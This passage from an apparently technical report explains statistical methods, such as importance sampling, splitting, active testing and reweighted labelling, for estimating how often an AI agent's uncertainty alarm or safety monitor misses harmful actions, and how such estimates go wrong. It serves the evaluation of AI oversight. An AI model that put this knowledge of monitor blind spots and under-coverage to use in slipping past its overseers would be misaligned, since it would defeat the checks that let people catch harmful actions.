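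Splitting was the only method to find violations of the rarest rule, but its estimate was about seven times the reference rate and varied enormously. The reference rate is also uncertain, since it rests on about five violations. When splitting dropped too many or too few runs, it often reached stages where every run had the same score, which left no better runs to copy.

Splitting can also supply the proposal that importance sampling needs. Norden and colleagues fitted a generative model to the failures splitting had found and used it as the proposal. They tested OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, on simulated motorways and estimated one failure every 1,250 miles, using about a hundredth of the simulations standard methods would need. They caution that the number of runs and how freely the copies move limit the kinds of failure splitting finds.

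### Splitting inside a language model

It is easy to make small random changes to a car's position but hard to make them to a sentence, because replacing one word can change its meaning. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, avoid this problem by changing the model's activations, its internal numbers, instead of its text. They estimate the probability that a random input makes a model select a particular next token. Their score is that token's margin over the strongest alternative, and the event occurs when the margin reaches zero.

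To keep the activations realistic, the method first fits a probability distribution to activations recorded from ordinary inputs. It then moves the copies in small steps guided by this distribution and rejects any step that takes the score below the current threshold.

Splitting was tested on small models with one, two or four layers, for events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Importance sampling over text often found no cases and so gave an estimate of zero. The strongest competing method, QLD, recombines parts of recorded activations as if they were independent. It never gave an estimate of zero, but it overestimated the rarest events. Splitting's estimates were centred closer to the true values but varied more from token to token.

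Which method is better depends on how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. Parulekar and Liu make this choice explicit with a scoring rule. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, the loss is

loss = ∫ (v − P) / (v + ε)^α dv, from v = P to v = P̂

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. When α is 1.5, an estimate ten times too low has about the same loss as one ten times too high, but when α is 2, its loss is nearly five times as large. With α at 1.5, splitting did better than QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied on the two-layer model, but QLD did better with α at 2 because it tends to overestimate. Someone deciding whether an agent is safe enough to use would normally want α at 2, since underestimating the missed-harm frequency could lead them to approve a dangerous agent.

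Splitting measures how often the event occurs under the fitted distribution, so if real activations reach extreme values more often than that distribution predicts, the estimate can be much too low. Parulekar and Liu traced several serious underestimates to this cause. Splitting may also find activations that no text could produce.

### Splitting text as the model writes it

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to unfinished responses. The method starts N responses to the same prompt, each with weight 1/N. At regular checkpoints, it sorts them into groups whose members should have similar chances of ending in the rare event. It then copies responses in small groups and removes some from large ones until the groups are about the same size, and divides each group's total weight equally among its members.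 If three responses with a combined weight of 0.003 become 100, each of the 100 has a weight of 0.00003. The final estimate is the total weight of the responses in which the event occurred.

The estimate is unbiased however the tester forms the groups, because all the text comes from the original model and every group keeps its total weight. Poorly chosen groups make the estimate less precise.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect using a small story-writing model and a prompt that produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. They used 14,336 samples per test and repeated each test with 40 random seeds. The gain is the number of plain Monte Carlo samples needed for the same precision, divided by the number the method used.

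| How the method groups unfinished stories | Average estimate, per million | Gain over plain Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 21.4 | 0.18 |
| By toxicity so far | 18.6 | 0.38 |
| By internal activations, then by toxicity | 12.9 | 2.16 |
| Reference, from about a million random samples | 12.4 | – |

A story's toxicity so far is a poor guide at the start, when almost every story is still harmless. The model's activations contain earlier signs that a story will turn toxic, so the best version used them up to the eighth checkpoint and the toxicity score after that. Even with this version, single estimates had a standard deviation 1.6 times the true probability. Using activations also requires access to the model's internals, which is unavailable for many commercial models.

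The weighted responses remain useful if the definition of the event changes. For another prompt, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the reference probability from 44 to 289 per million. The version that grouped by activations and then toxicity gave an estimate of 285 per million from the old samples. Two methods that had learned proposals for the original event gave 113 and 121, because those proposals rarely produced the milder cases that now counted. For an agent, one set of runs could similarly be used to estimate both P(H) and P(M), or to show how the missed-harm frequency changes with the alarm threshold.

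## Estimating the miss rate from a skewed test set

Importance sampling and splitting estimate the probability of one event at a time. The miss rate R is a ratio of two probabilities, P(M)/P(H), and a tester can estimate both from the same tests. Every miss is also a harmful misprediction, so a chance excess of misses raises both estimates, and the error of the ratio needs its own formula.

### A ratio of two weighted sums

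Suppose the tester draws n scenarios from the proposal q and runs them. Let Hᵢ be 1 if test i ends in a harmful misprediction and 0 if not, and let Mᵢ be 1 if it ends in a miss. Then

estimate of R = Σ wᵢ · Mᵢ / Σ wᵢ · Hᵢ

Dividing the upper sum by n gives the usual unbiased estimate of P(M), and dividing the lower sum by n gives the one for P(H). In the ratio, n cancels, as does any other constant that multiplies every weight, so the tester needs to know p and q only up to a constant factor. A tester who keeps logged scenarios with probability √g(x), as Uesato and colleagues did, can weight each one by 1/√g(x) without calculating their constant c. Estimating P(M) alone would still require c.

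With the same weights as before and the expected counts from 10,000 actions of each class, the equal-numbers test of the database agent gives

(0.8 × 2.967 + 40 × 0.03 + 200 × 0.003) / (1 × 2.967 + 100 × 0.03 + 2,000 × 0.003) = 4.17 / 11.97 = 35%

This is the true miss rate, whereas the raw count gave 11%.

A real test returns whole numbers, and one routine case carries about as much weight as all 100 unusual ones. The estimated miss rate therefore depends mostly on a single case, even when it is based on 2,100 harmful mispredictions. If the test finds one harmful misprediction among the routine actions, the estimate is 40% if the alarm missed it and 15% if the alarm caught it. If the test finds none, the estimate is 20%.

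### Bias and standard error

The two sums are unbiased, but their ratio is biased because the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. Extra routine cases in the test raise the estimate, but they also enlarge the lower sum, which limits the rise. A shortage of routine cases therefore lowers the estimate by more than an equal excess raises it. Over many repetitions of the equal-numbers test, the estimate would average about 32%.

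This bias shrinks quickly as the sample grows. In *Active Evaluation of Predictive Models*, Sawade (2013) bounds the bias by C/n, where C is a constant, for a family of ratios that includes precision, recall and the miss rate. The standard error shrinks only as 1/√n, so in a large test it is much bigger than the bias. In an experiment with a spam filter, Sawade found the bias negligible except in very small samples.

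The standard error comes from the delta method, which replaces a complicated function of averages with a straight-line approximation near the true values. The error of the estimate is exactly

estimate − R = Σ wᵢ · (Mᵢ − R · Hᵢ) / Σ wᵢ · Hᵢ

In a large test the lower sum is close to n · P(H), so the approximation treats it as fixed. The quantity M − R·H is 1 − R for a miss, −R for a harmful misprediction that raised an alarm, and 0 for everything else. Its weighted average is P(M) − R · P(H), which is zero. The variance is therefore

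variance ≈ (average of w² · (M − R·H)² under q) / (n · P(H)²)

For random testing, every weight is 1 and the formula reduces to R(1 − R)/(n · P(H)), which is the ordinary variance of a proportion with the expected number of harmful mispredictions as the sample size. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020) derive the same expression for recall in *Needle in a Haystack*. For the database agent, a standard error of 10 percentage points requires about 57,000 random tests, which should contain 23 harmful mispredictions.

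After a skewed test, the tester can estimate the standard error from the results themselves:

standard error ≈ √( Σ wᵢ² · (Mᵢ − R̂ · Hᵢ)² ) / Σ wᵢ · Hᵢ

where R̂ is the estimated miss rate. If the equal-numbers test finds one routine harmful misprediction and the alarm missed it, this gives about 15 percentage points. Nearly all of that comes from the one routine case.

### The best proposal for a miss rate

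To choose a proposal, the tester needs the variance as a function of q. Let h(x) be the chance that scenario x ends in a harmful misprediction, and m(x) the chance that the alarm misses such a misprediction if it happens. The average of (M − R·H)² in scenario x is then

v(x) = h · [ m · (1 − R)² + (1 − m) · R² ] = h · [ m · (1 − 2R) + R² ]

The rest of the argument is the one that gave the best proposal for a single probability, with v in place of the failure probability f. The best proposal is therefore proportional to p√v:

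q(x) proportional to p(x) · √( h · [ m · (1 − 2R) + R² ] )

Sawade proves the general version of this result for the whole family of ratios.

This proposal differs from the best one for estimating the missed-harm frequency P(M), which is proportional to p√(hm). If the alarm always catches the harm in a scenario, m is zero and testing that scenario adds nothing to an estimate of P(M). Those tests still help estimate R, because its denominator includes every harmful misprediction, caught or not. When R is 35%, a scenario whose harm the alarm always misses should get about 1.9 times as many tests as an equally common and equally harmful one whose harm it always catches. When R is 5%, the factor is 19. When R is 50%, the formula no longer depends on m, so the share of tests among equally common scenarios depends only on the chance of harm.

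The next table applies the formulas to the database agent. The last column gives the number of harmful mispredictions that each test should find.

| Test design | Routine | Unusual | Hazardous | Tests for a standard error of 10 points | Harmful mispredictions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 98.9% | 1% | 0.1% | 57,000 | 23 |
| Equal classes | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 68,000 | 4,700 |
| Best allocation | 90% | 7.4% | 2.6% | 28,000 | 170 |

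The equal-classes design finds about 4,700 harmful mispredictions, 200 times as many as random testing, but it still needs more tests than random testing because only two or three of those mispredictions involve routine actions. The best allocation puts 90% of its tests on the safest class of action and needs half as many tests as random testing. It should also find only two or three harmful mispredictions among routine actions, so the large-sample formula is a rough guide here.

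Choosing tests by class can't improve on this factor of two, so larger savings need features that predict harm within a class. Suppose, as in the section on importance sampling, that routine actions go wrong only in an identifiable 1% of cases, such as price updates that touch archived orders. The best proposal distribution then concentrates on those updates and reaches the same standard error with about 1,000 tests. It leaves all other routine actions untested, so a careful tester would reserve some tests for them in case they also go wrong.

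A tester who could recognise every harmful misprediction in advance would test nothing else. The best mixture would then be half misses and half caught cases, whatever R is, and the variance would be [2R(1 − R)]²/n. For the database agent, 21 tests would give a standard error of 10 points. Drawing harmful mispredictions at random, without regard to the alarm, would take 23 tests to reach the same precision. Almost all the effort of measuring this miss rate therefore goes into finding harmful mispredictions. Balancing misses against caught cases matters more when the alarm rarely misses. At a miss rate of 5%, it cuts the number of tests by a factor of five.

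### Choosing which logged actions to label

A company that already runs an agent has a log of what the agent did, what it predicted and how high the uncertainty signal was. This log serves as the base distribution, so the company doesn't need to run new simulations. Labelling is the expensive step, because a person has to work out whether each prediction was wrong and whether the action did harm. The company therefore has to choose a few thousand actions to label out of perhaps a million.

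The log shows whether each action raised an alarm, so m is either 0 or 1 and the best proposal is simpler. It gives each silent action a selection probability proportional to (1 − R)√h, and each action that raised an alarm a probability proportional to R√h. The tester still has to guess R and h, but wrong guesses only make the estimate less precise, as long as every action that might be harmful has some chance of selection.

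*Active Estimation of F-Measures* (Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer, 2010) introduced this approach for the F-measure, a weighted mean of precision and recall. In his later dissertation, Sawade tested it on a spam filter trained on 42,165 emails and applied to 33,296 newer ones. About 5% of all the emails he collected were spam, and the filter missed 2.3% of the spam in the newer set. He used the filter's own probabilities as the guesses. Over 1,000 repetitions, fewer than 150 labels chosen this way estimated recall as accurately as 800 chosen at random. The share of spam missed is one minus recall, so this is close to a test of the miss-rate estimator, although spam is over 100 times as common as harmful mispredictions are for the database agent.

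Some actions also take longer to label than others. Checking a customer look-up might take a minute, while working out what a bulk deletion destroyed might take an hour. Sawade shows that the best proposal then divides each action's chance of selection by the square root of its checking time. An action that takes 25 times as long to check should get a fifth of the tests it would otherwise receive. When the most informative cases also take the longest to check, much of the advantage over random selection disappears.

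A fixed proposal relies on the first guess at h. Marchant and Rubinstein instead revise the proposal as labels arrive. They sort the pool into 256 groups by the classifier's score and begin by trusting the scores. After each batch of labels, a statistical model updates the estimated share of positive cases in every group, and in one version neighbouring groups share information. The tester draws the next batch from the revised proposal. To keep the estimate sound, they weight each label using the proposal in use when the tester drew it, and they set a minimum that stops the selection probability of any relevant case from falling to zero too early.

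They tested the method on seven datasets, four of which involved matching records that describe the same thing in two databases. In the most imbalanced of these four, about one pair in 3,400 was a match, which is slightly rarer than harmful mispredictions for the database agent. After 2,000 labels, their method had the lowest or joint lowest error in estimating the F-measure on six of the seven datasets. On a set of products from two online shops, random sampling had a mean squared error at least ten times that of the skewed methods. Revising the proposal helped little when the classifier's scores were already accurate, and random sampling was competitive when the two classes were closer in size.

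The same labels can be used for every threshold. With 5,000 labels from the product data, Marchant and Rubinstein estimated recall and precision at 1,024 thresholds. The curves from skewed sampling stayed close to the true one, while those from random sampling varied too much to be useful for choosing a threshold. For an uncertainty signal, such a curve would show how the miss rate and false alarms change together. A tester who plans to reuse labels this way should mix some random draws into the proposal so that it does not fit one threshold too closely.

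### Active testing

The methods so far can draw the same action twice, which wastes effort in a small pool. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, choose actions one at a time and never repeat one. Each choice can depend on all the labels so far. Suppose the pool contains N actions and the tester will label n of them. If the k-th choice had probability q_k among the actions still unlabelled, its weight is

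v_k = 1 + (N − n)/(N − k) · ( 1/((N − k + 1) · q_k) − 1 )

If every choice is uniformly random, q_k is 1/(N − k + 1) and every weight is 1. The weights are also 1 if the tester labels the whole pool, because nothing remains to estimate. Otherwise, actions that were less likely to be chosen get larger weights. With 100 labels from a pool of 1,000, the first action has a weight of about 0.19 if its chance of selection was ten times the average, and about 9.1 if it was a tenth of the average.

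With these weights, the average loss is an unbiased estimate of the pool's average loss, no matter how the choices depended on earlier labels. The weights do not depend on what is being counted, so a tester can use them in both sums of the miss-rate estimate. Each sum is unbiased, but their ratio again has a small bias.

Kossen and colleagues show that, for estimating an average loss, the best probability of choosing a case to label is proportional to its expected loss. They train a second model, called a surrogate, to predict that loss. The surrogate should make different mistakes from the model under test, because otherwise testers will rarely choose the cases that both models get wrong. They also warn against labelling the least certain cases and taking a plain average, which overstates the loss because those cases are harder than most.

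Retraining a surrogate after every label takes too much computation for large language models. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, avoid this by putting a few labelled examples in a language model's prompt and leaving that surrogate unchanged. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters could guide the testing of a model ten times its size. On four text-classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, the median error in estimating average loss was 32% lower than with random sampling. Every example contributes to average loss, so these results do not show how well a fixed surrogate would find rare harm.

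Wrong labels made the method do badly in one case, where the 70-billion-parameter model was both the surrogate and the model under test on the film reviews. Removing the 136 sentences on which the model had the highest loss fixed the problem, and about two thirds of those sentences had wrong labels. Because the model was confident in its answers on these sentences, it probably gave them a low chance of selection, so any that were selected had both a high loss and a large weight. Wrong labels could distort a miss rate in the same way, because a harmless silent action wrongly labelled as harmful counts as a miss, with a large weight if it looked safe.

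### Adding cheap automatic labels

A company could also have a language model judge every action in the log, at little cost, and keep human reviewers for a small sample. Taking the judge's verdicts as true labels would carry its mistakes straight into the estimate. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, use cheap labels only to reduce the variance. For the average of some loss, such as the share of actions that end in a miss, their estimate is

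estimate = (1/n) · Σ v_k · ( loss_k − λ · (cheap loss_k − average cheap loss) )

The cheap loss is calculated from the cheap labels and averaged over the whole pool, so the tester knows its average exactly. The term in the inner brackets averages zero, so subtracting it leaves the estimate unbiased for any fixed λ. If a sample contains too many actions that the judge labels harmful, the correction lowers the estimate to compensate.

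The benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between the weighted estimate and the correction. The best λ multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², so a correlation of 0.8 cuts it by 64%. If the estimate and the correction vary by similar amounts, setting λ to 1 reduces the variance only when ρ is above about 0.5, and setting it to 0.5 does so only when ρ is above about 0.25. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues also estimate λ from the labels as they arrive, which introduces a bias that disappears in large samples.

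They tested the method on four tables of numerical data and two image datasets, with 500 labels per test and 1,000 repetitions. It usually had a lower error than random sampling and earlier forms of active testing. On one image dataset, the version with λ = 1 did about as well as random sampling. Active testing without the correction did worse than random sampling on both image datasets, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses poorly. Sampling guided by a poor surrogate can therefore need more labels than random sampling to reach the same error.

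For an agent, the gain would depend on whether the judge correctly labels the harmful actions that the uncertainty signal misses. If the judge is a similar model that makes the same mistakes, it will label those actions safe. Its labels could then match the human labels on almost every action and still barely reduce the error in the estimated miss rate.

### When people review only the alarms

People often review only the actions that raised an alarm. Such a review can never find a miss, so it gives a miss rate of zero however poor the signal is. Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when only patients with a positive screening test get the definitive examination, so nobody learns how many ill patients tested negative.

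Suppose the database agent takes a million actions in a week and raises 10,000 alarms. Reviewers check all of the alarms and find 260 harmful mispredictions. The other 139 are among the 990,000 actions that raised no alarm. If customer complaints reveal 40 of those, the company would calculate a miss rate of 40/300, or 13%. The true rate is 35%, and checking the alarms more thoroughly would not bring the estimate closer to it.

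To correct this, the reviewers must also label some silent actions, chosen at random with known probabilities. If they label one silent action in 50, each miss they find stands for 50. They should expect to find about three misses, which would give an estimate of 150/410, or 37%. Two would give 28%, and four would give 43%. The estimate is still imprecise after 19,800 extra reviews, but it measures the right quantity and becomes more precise as the reviewers label more silent actions.

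Testers can improve the estimate faster by choosing riskier silent actions more often. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) proposes a way to do this for classifiers that a company uses daily. The tester divides the cases into groups, or strata, and allots labels to each group in proportion to its size. Within a group, cases with a higher predicted risk are more likely to be selected. The tester then weights the results within each group and combines the groups in proportion to their size.

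Marsigli and Lopez de Haro measured efficiency as the mean squared error of random sampling divided by that of their method. Efficiency was 9.0 with 100 labels on a set of handwritten digits with an error rate of about 1%. It was 1.65 with 50 labels on a breast-cancer dataset, where the same risk scores without the groups did slightly worse than random sampling. But on a smaller set of digits, plain importance sampling was more efficient than the grouped version, at 3.4 versus 2.2. All these figures are for overall error rates. For the database agent, allocating labels to each class in proportion to its size would work poorly, because hazardous actions would receive only 0.1% of them.

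Verification bias may also affect the 17% miss rate that Anthropic measured on real sessions. If people were less likely to notice the dangerous actions that the classifier let through, the true rate is higher.

### Cases with an unknown chance of selection

Many of the most informative failures come from incident reports, customer complaints or red teams (people whose job is to make the system fail). Nobody knows how likely such a case was to enter the collection, so it has no importance weight.

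The tester can put cases from the agent's own log in a separate group, called a certainty stratum, where each case counts once and represents only itself. The random sample then covers the rest of the log. In the example above, the company would count the 40 misses found through complaints as 40, remove them from the log and sample one in 50 of the remaining silent actions. Those actions contain 99 misses, so the sample should include two, which stand for 100. The estimated miss rate is 140/400, or 35%. If the company had instead given all 42 misses a weight of 50, the estimate would have been 89%. Without any weights, it would have been 14%.

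This method works however people found the 40 cases, provided that the cases occurred in the period under study, that none is counted twice, and that every remaining action that could be harmful has a known chance of selection. It improves precision only a little, because the uncertainty about the other 99 misses remains.

A red team often invents scenarios that never occurred in the log. Each should count in proportion to p(x), its probability in real use, which the tester may not know even roughly. But if none of the red team's scenarios appears among a million logged actions, their combined probability is below about three in a million, with 95% confidence. Together they could then account for at most about 2% of the database agent's missed-harm frequency. This limit holds only if the tester can recognise a match in the log and future use resembles past use. Future use would stop resembling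 past use if an attacker learned of the same weakness.

Another approach is to estimate the weights. The tester mixes the hand-picked scenarios with a random sample from the log and trains a classifier to tell the two apart. If a(x) is the classifier's probability that scenario x was hand-picked, then

p(x)/q(x) ≈ (1 − a(x))/a(x) · (number hand-picked / number from the log)

This density ratio replaces the importance weight. With 500 hand-picked scenarios and 5,000 from the log, a scenario with a(x) of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.011, and one with 0.05 gets 1.9. If the correct a(x) for the second scenario were 0.025, its weight should have been 3.9. An error of a few percentage points in the classifier can therefore change the weights of the scenarios that matter most by a factor of two.

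Density ratios also depend on two stronger assumptions. The red team must have had some chance of picking every kind of scenario in which harm occurs, and among scenarios that look the same to the classifier, its choice must not have depended on the outcome. Red teams usually break the second assumption because they try many things and report only what worked. If a collection contains only misses, the estimated miss rate is 100% under any set of weights. To correct for this, the tester would need a record of every attempt, including the harmless ones and those that set off the alarm.

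A tester can also use a model's predictions instead of weights. In *Active Surrogate Estimators*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) train a surrogate on whatever labelled cases are available, from any source, then use it to predict the loss for every case in the pool and average the predictions. In their image-classification tests, this was more accurate than weighted active testing for the same number of labels. But if the surrogate cannot represent how errors arise, the estimate will be biased, and more labels will not remove the bias. When Berrada and colleagues tried the method with their fixed surrogates, it did well on one dataset but usually much worse than the weighted method on the others.

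Hand-picked cases are most dependable for deciding where to sample. A tester can train the harm predictor, h, on them and then draw a new test set from the resulting proposal with known probabilities. Failures that the red team overlooked then make the estimate less precise, but they do not bias the two weighted sums as long as the proposal has some chance of selecting them.

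## How reweighted estimates go wrong and how to tell

A reweighted estimate can be right on average and still too low in most tests. Suppose the tester of the database agent can run only 1,000 actions from each class, a tenth as many as in the equal-numbers test. The expected number of harmful mispredictions is 200 among the hazardous actions, 10 among the unusual ones, and only 0.1 among the routine ones. In about 90% of such tests, the tester would find no harmful mispredictions among the routine actions, although routine actions account for 57% of all misses in real use.

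The table shows what the tester would report if the other two classes produced their expected counts. The true miss rate is 35% and the true missed-harm frequency is 0.000139.

| Harmful mispredictions among the routine actions | Share of tests | Estimated miss rate | Its estimated standard error | Estimated missed-harm frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 20% | 6 points | 0.00006 |
| One, which the alarm missed | 7% | 81% | 14 points | 0.00105 |
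| One, which the alarm caught | 2% | 5% | 4 points | 0.00006 |

Over many repetitions, the estimated missed-harm frequency averages exactly 0.000139, the true value, because the 8% of tests that find a routine miss overestimate it by a factor of seven or more, while the other 92% give less than half the true value. The estimated miss rate is a ratio, and its bias is still large at this sample size, so even its average, about 24%, differs from the true rate.

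### Why the standard error looks good

The tester calculates the standard error from the same results as the estimate, by summing the squared weights of the failures found. A kind of failure missing from the test adds nothing to either sum, so the standard error shrinks along with the estimate. In the first row of the table, the missed-harm frequency is estimated at 0.00006 with a standard error of 0.00002, which seems to rule out the true value. The real standard error of this design is about 0.00028, 14 times as large.

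This fault, called under-coverage, occurs when the proposal distribution samples some failures far too rarely given how often they occur in real use. Every routine action still has some chance of selection, so the support condition holds and the estimate is still provably unbiased. The learned proposal that drifted towards unlikely failures in Innes and Ramamoorthy's lane-change tests had the same fault.

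*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) analyses a case simple enough to work out exactly. A scenario is a single number x drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The system fails if x is at least γ or at most −kγ. The tester knows only about the first kind of failure, so the proposal is the same bell curve centred on γ.

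If γ is 4 and k is 0.75, the system fails above 4 and below −3. The true failure probability is 0.00138, nearly all of it from below −3. With 10,000 draws centred on 4, the tester would report about 0.000032, which is 44 times too low, with an estimated relative error of about 2%. The proposal produces a value below −3 about once in 800 billion draws. If one of the 10,000 draws were below −3, its weight would be at least 485 million and the estimated probability would be at least 48,000. The estimator is unbiased only because these rare, enormous estimates raise its average to the true probability.

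Arief and colleagues prove that as failures become rarer, the true relative error grows exponentially with γ, while the relative error the tester calculates stays small with high probability.

### Covering every kind of failure

A proposal avoids the problem if it covers all the "dominating points" of the failure set. These are the most likely failures, each in its own part of the scenario space. For scenarios with several variables, all following standard bell curves, a point a covers a failure x if

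a · (x − a) ≥ 0

where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the products. Geometrically, x lies beyond a flat wall that passes through a and faces the centre. The dominating points are a set of failures that together cover all the others, with none to spare. In the example they are 4 and −3.

The proposal is then a mixture of bell curves, one centred on each dominating point. If the curve at a has a share α of the mixture, every failure x that a covers has a weight of at most

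(1/α) · exp(−|a|²/2 − a · (x − a)) ≤ (1/α) · exp(−|a|²/2)

where |a| is the distance from the centre to a. For the dominating point nearest the centre, exp(−|a|²/2) is roughly the failure probability itself, apart from factors that change much more slowly. No failure can therefore have a weight that is enormous compared with P(F), and the variance stays under control.

Arief and colleagues say such an estimate has an efficiency certificate. For any chosen error and confidence level, the number of tests it needs grows only as a power of log(1/P(F)), whereas plain Monte Carlo needs a number proportional to 1/P(F). The certificate holds only if the tester finds every dominating point, and a tester who can only run and observe the system cannot guarantee that.

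### Settling for an upper bound

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, therefore give up on estimating the failure probability itself and estimate a number that should be above it. Their method, Deep-PrAE, assumes that failures are "orthogonally monotone": if a scenario fails, so does any scenario that is at least as extreme in every variable. Each safe run then shows that all milder scenarios are safe too. The method has two stages:

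1. Collect safe and failing runs by any method, such as cross-entropy, and train a neural network to separate them. Then adjust the network's threshold until it marks as a possible failure every scenario that no safe run has ruled out.
2. Find all the dominating points of this enlarged failure set by numerical optimisation, which is possible because the network's formula is known. Draw new scenarios from the matching mixture and estimate the probability of the enlarged set.

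The second stage needs no further simulation, because the network determines which scenarios count. The bound is still valid if the network is poorly trained, but it is looser.

In a test with two variables and two dominating points, the true failure probability was as low as 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴. Cross-entropy with a single bell curve found only one of the points. Its estimates were about 50% too low, yet their reported relative error was usually below 5%. Multilevel splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. Cross-entropy with two bell curves did well, and Deep-PrAE gave valid upper bounds even though its first stage used samples from the faulty single-curve method.

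Adding more bell curves does not always solve the problem. In a second test, Arief and colleagues counted any point outside a five-dimensional ball as a failure, which gives infinitely many dominating points. Cross-entropy's estimates were still too low with 25, 50 and 75 curves, and the reported errors were again small. In a third test, on a ten-step random walk, Deep-PrAE's bounds were up to 2.5 times the true probability.

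The last test simulated a car following a human driver who changes speed at random 15 times in a minute. A simpler version of the method, which used the safe runs directly without a neural network, produced 5,644 dominating points, many of them redundant, while Deep-PrAE needed only 42. Arief and colleagues say that Deep-PrAE could check whether the crash rate was below 1 in 100 million with 1,000 simulations, taking about 400 seconds, while plain Monte Carlo would need 3.7 months. The 1% relative error they quote describes the precision of the bound, and how far the bound is from the true crash rate is unknown. Their evidence that the crashes are monotone is only visual, from plots of a few variables at a time.

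Misses are unlikely to be monotone, because a more extreme scenario usually does more harm but is also more likely to set off the alarm, in which case it is not a miss. A tester could instead subtract a lower bound on caught harmful mispredictions from an upper bound on all harmful mispredictions, but if both bounds are loose, the result can be too loose to use. The method also needs scenarios described by numbers with a clear order from mild to extreme, which database commands lack.

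In the talk *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning*, Arief (2025) recommended the method when an upper bound on the failure rate is enough, but called it "not very useful" for estimating the rate accurately. With many variables, the bound becomes loose, and it can be hard to guarantee that the true rate lies below it.

### Long scenarios

Long scenarios also make the weights very uneven, because a run's weight is the product of the ratios at all its steps. Suppose each of an agent's tool calls returns an error with probability 0.1 in real use, and the tester raises this to 0.2. Each step with an error then multiplies the run's weight by 0.1/0.2, or 0.5, and each step without one multiplies it by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125.

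The usual measure of the damage is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size is roughly the number of runs drawn at random from real use that would be as informative as the weighted runs. It equals the actual number of runs when all the weights are equal. In this example, the average squared weight is 1.0625 to the power of the number of steps, which gives the following effective sample sizes for 10,000 runs.

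| Steps per run | Typical weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.64 | 5,450 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 480 |
| 100 | 0.012 | 23 |
| 200 | 0.00014 | less than 1 |

The average weight is 1 in every row, so at 200 steps a few huge weights offset thousands of tiny ones. More than half of real 200-step runs contain 20 errors or fewer, but only about one test run in 9,000 does, and each such test run has a weight of at least 1,500.

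An upper limit on the weights doesn't protect an estimate if the limit is extremely high. In *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024) tested a proposal with heavier tails than the target distribution, a standard precaution that keeps every weight below a fixed limit. With 128 variables, only a few of 10,000 draws had a weight noticeably above zero. With 1,024 variables, the limit was about 2 × 10⁷⁷.

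They also cite a rule that the smallest usable sample is roughly the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the base distribution and the proposal. The divergence adds up over steps, so each added step multiplies the required sample. The tool-call example needs at least 1,500 runs for 200 steps and at least 2.4 million for 400. Skewing only a few critical steps, as Feng and colleagues did in their traffic simulations, keeps the divergence small.

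### What the weights can reveal

The effective sample size is the most common diagnostic, but its usual form is badly suited to rare failures. In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018), Elvira, Martino and Robert point out that the formula uses only the weights and ignores the quantity the tester wants to estimate. If the proposal is the base distribution, every weight is 1 and the effective sample size equals the number of tests, even when that is far too few to estimate a very rare event. The effective sample size also never falls below 1, so it cannot show that an estimate has infinite variance.

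In the database test with 1,000 actions per class, the usual formula gives about 1,020 out of 3,000 whether or not the test found any routine harm, because the formula depends only on the test's design.

Elvira and colleagues suggest multiplying each weight by the size of the quantity being estimated. For a miss rate, this amounts to counting only the harmful mispredictions:

ESS for harmful cases = (Σ wᵢ · Hᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² · Hᵢ

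This version gives 1.7 if the test finds one routine harmful misprediction, a clear sign that a single case decides the result, but 75 if it finds none. The figure is therefore most reassuring in the 90% of tests where the estimated miss rate is too low.

Another diagnostic is how heavy the tail of the weights is. Vehtari and colleagues estimate this by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest 20% of the n weights, or to the largest 3√n if that is fewer. The distribution's shape parameter k is higher when the tail is heavier, and the weights have finite variance if k is below 0.5. Vehtari and colleagues consider estimates reliable if k is below 0.7, or below 1 − 1/log₁₀(n) for samples smaller than about 2,000. When k is 0.7, halving the error takes about ten times as many tests, compared with four times in ordinary sampling. A reliable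 estimate needs about 10 to the power of 1/(1 − k) tests, which is 100 when k is 0.5, about 2,200 when it is 0.7 and 10 billion when it is 0.9.

This diagnostic extrapolates from the weights already drawn, so it can expose a proposal whose largest weights have not yet appeared. It found this problem in the test with up to 1,024 variables. But the extrapolation needs weights that vary smoothly. The database test has only three different weights, and a run without routine harm gives no sign of the largest ones. Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge that a heavy tail can look thin in a small sample, although they have seen this only in an artificial example and with very small samples.

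The example with failures above 4 and below −3 shows a limit of all such diagnostics. The same proposal works very well for a system that fails only above 4. With 10,000 draws, the tester would get identical results for the two systems in all but about one test in 80 million, so nothing calculated from those results can tell them apart. Both diagnostics signal trouble for both systems when applied to all the weights, because the proposal is so far from the base distribution. When applied only to the failures, they signal no trouble for either system, and the effective sample size is about 1,800.

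Telling the two systems apart requires evidence from outside the test. Evaluators can collect failures found in other ways, such as by adaptive stress testing, a red team or customer complaints, and calculate the weight each would have had. Suppose a test finds no harm in routine cases, and a customer then reports a miss on a routine price update. That miss would have a weight of 2.97, about 100 times the largest weight among the harmful mispredictions in the test. One such case is enough to show under-coverage, even though nobody knows how likely it was to be reported.

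### Keeping some plain random tests

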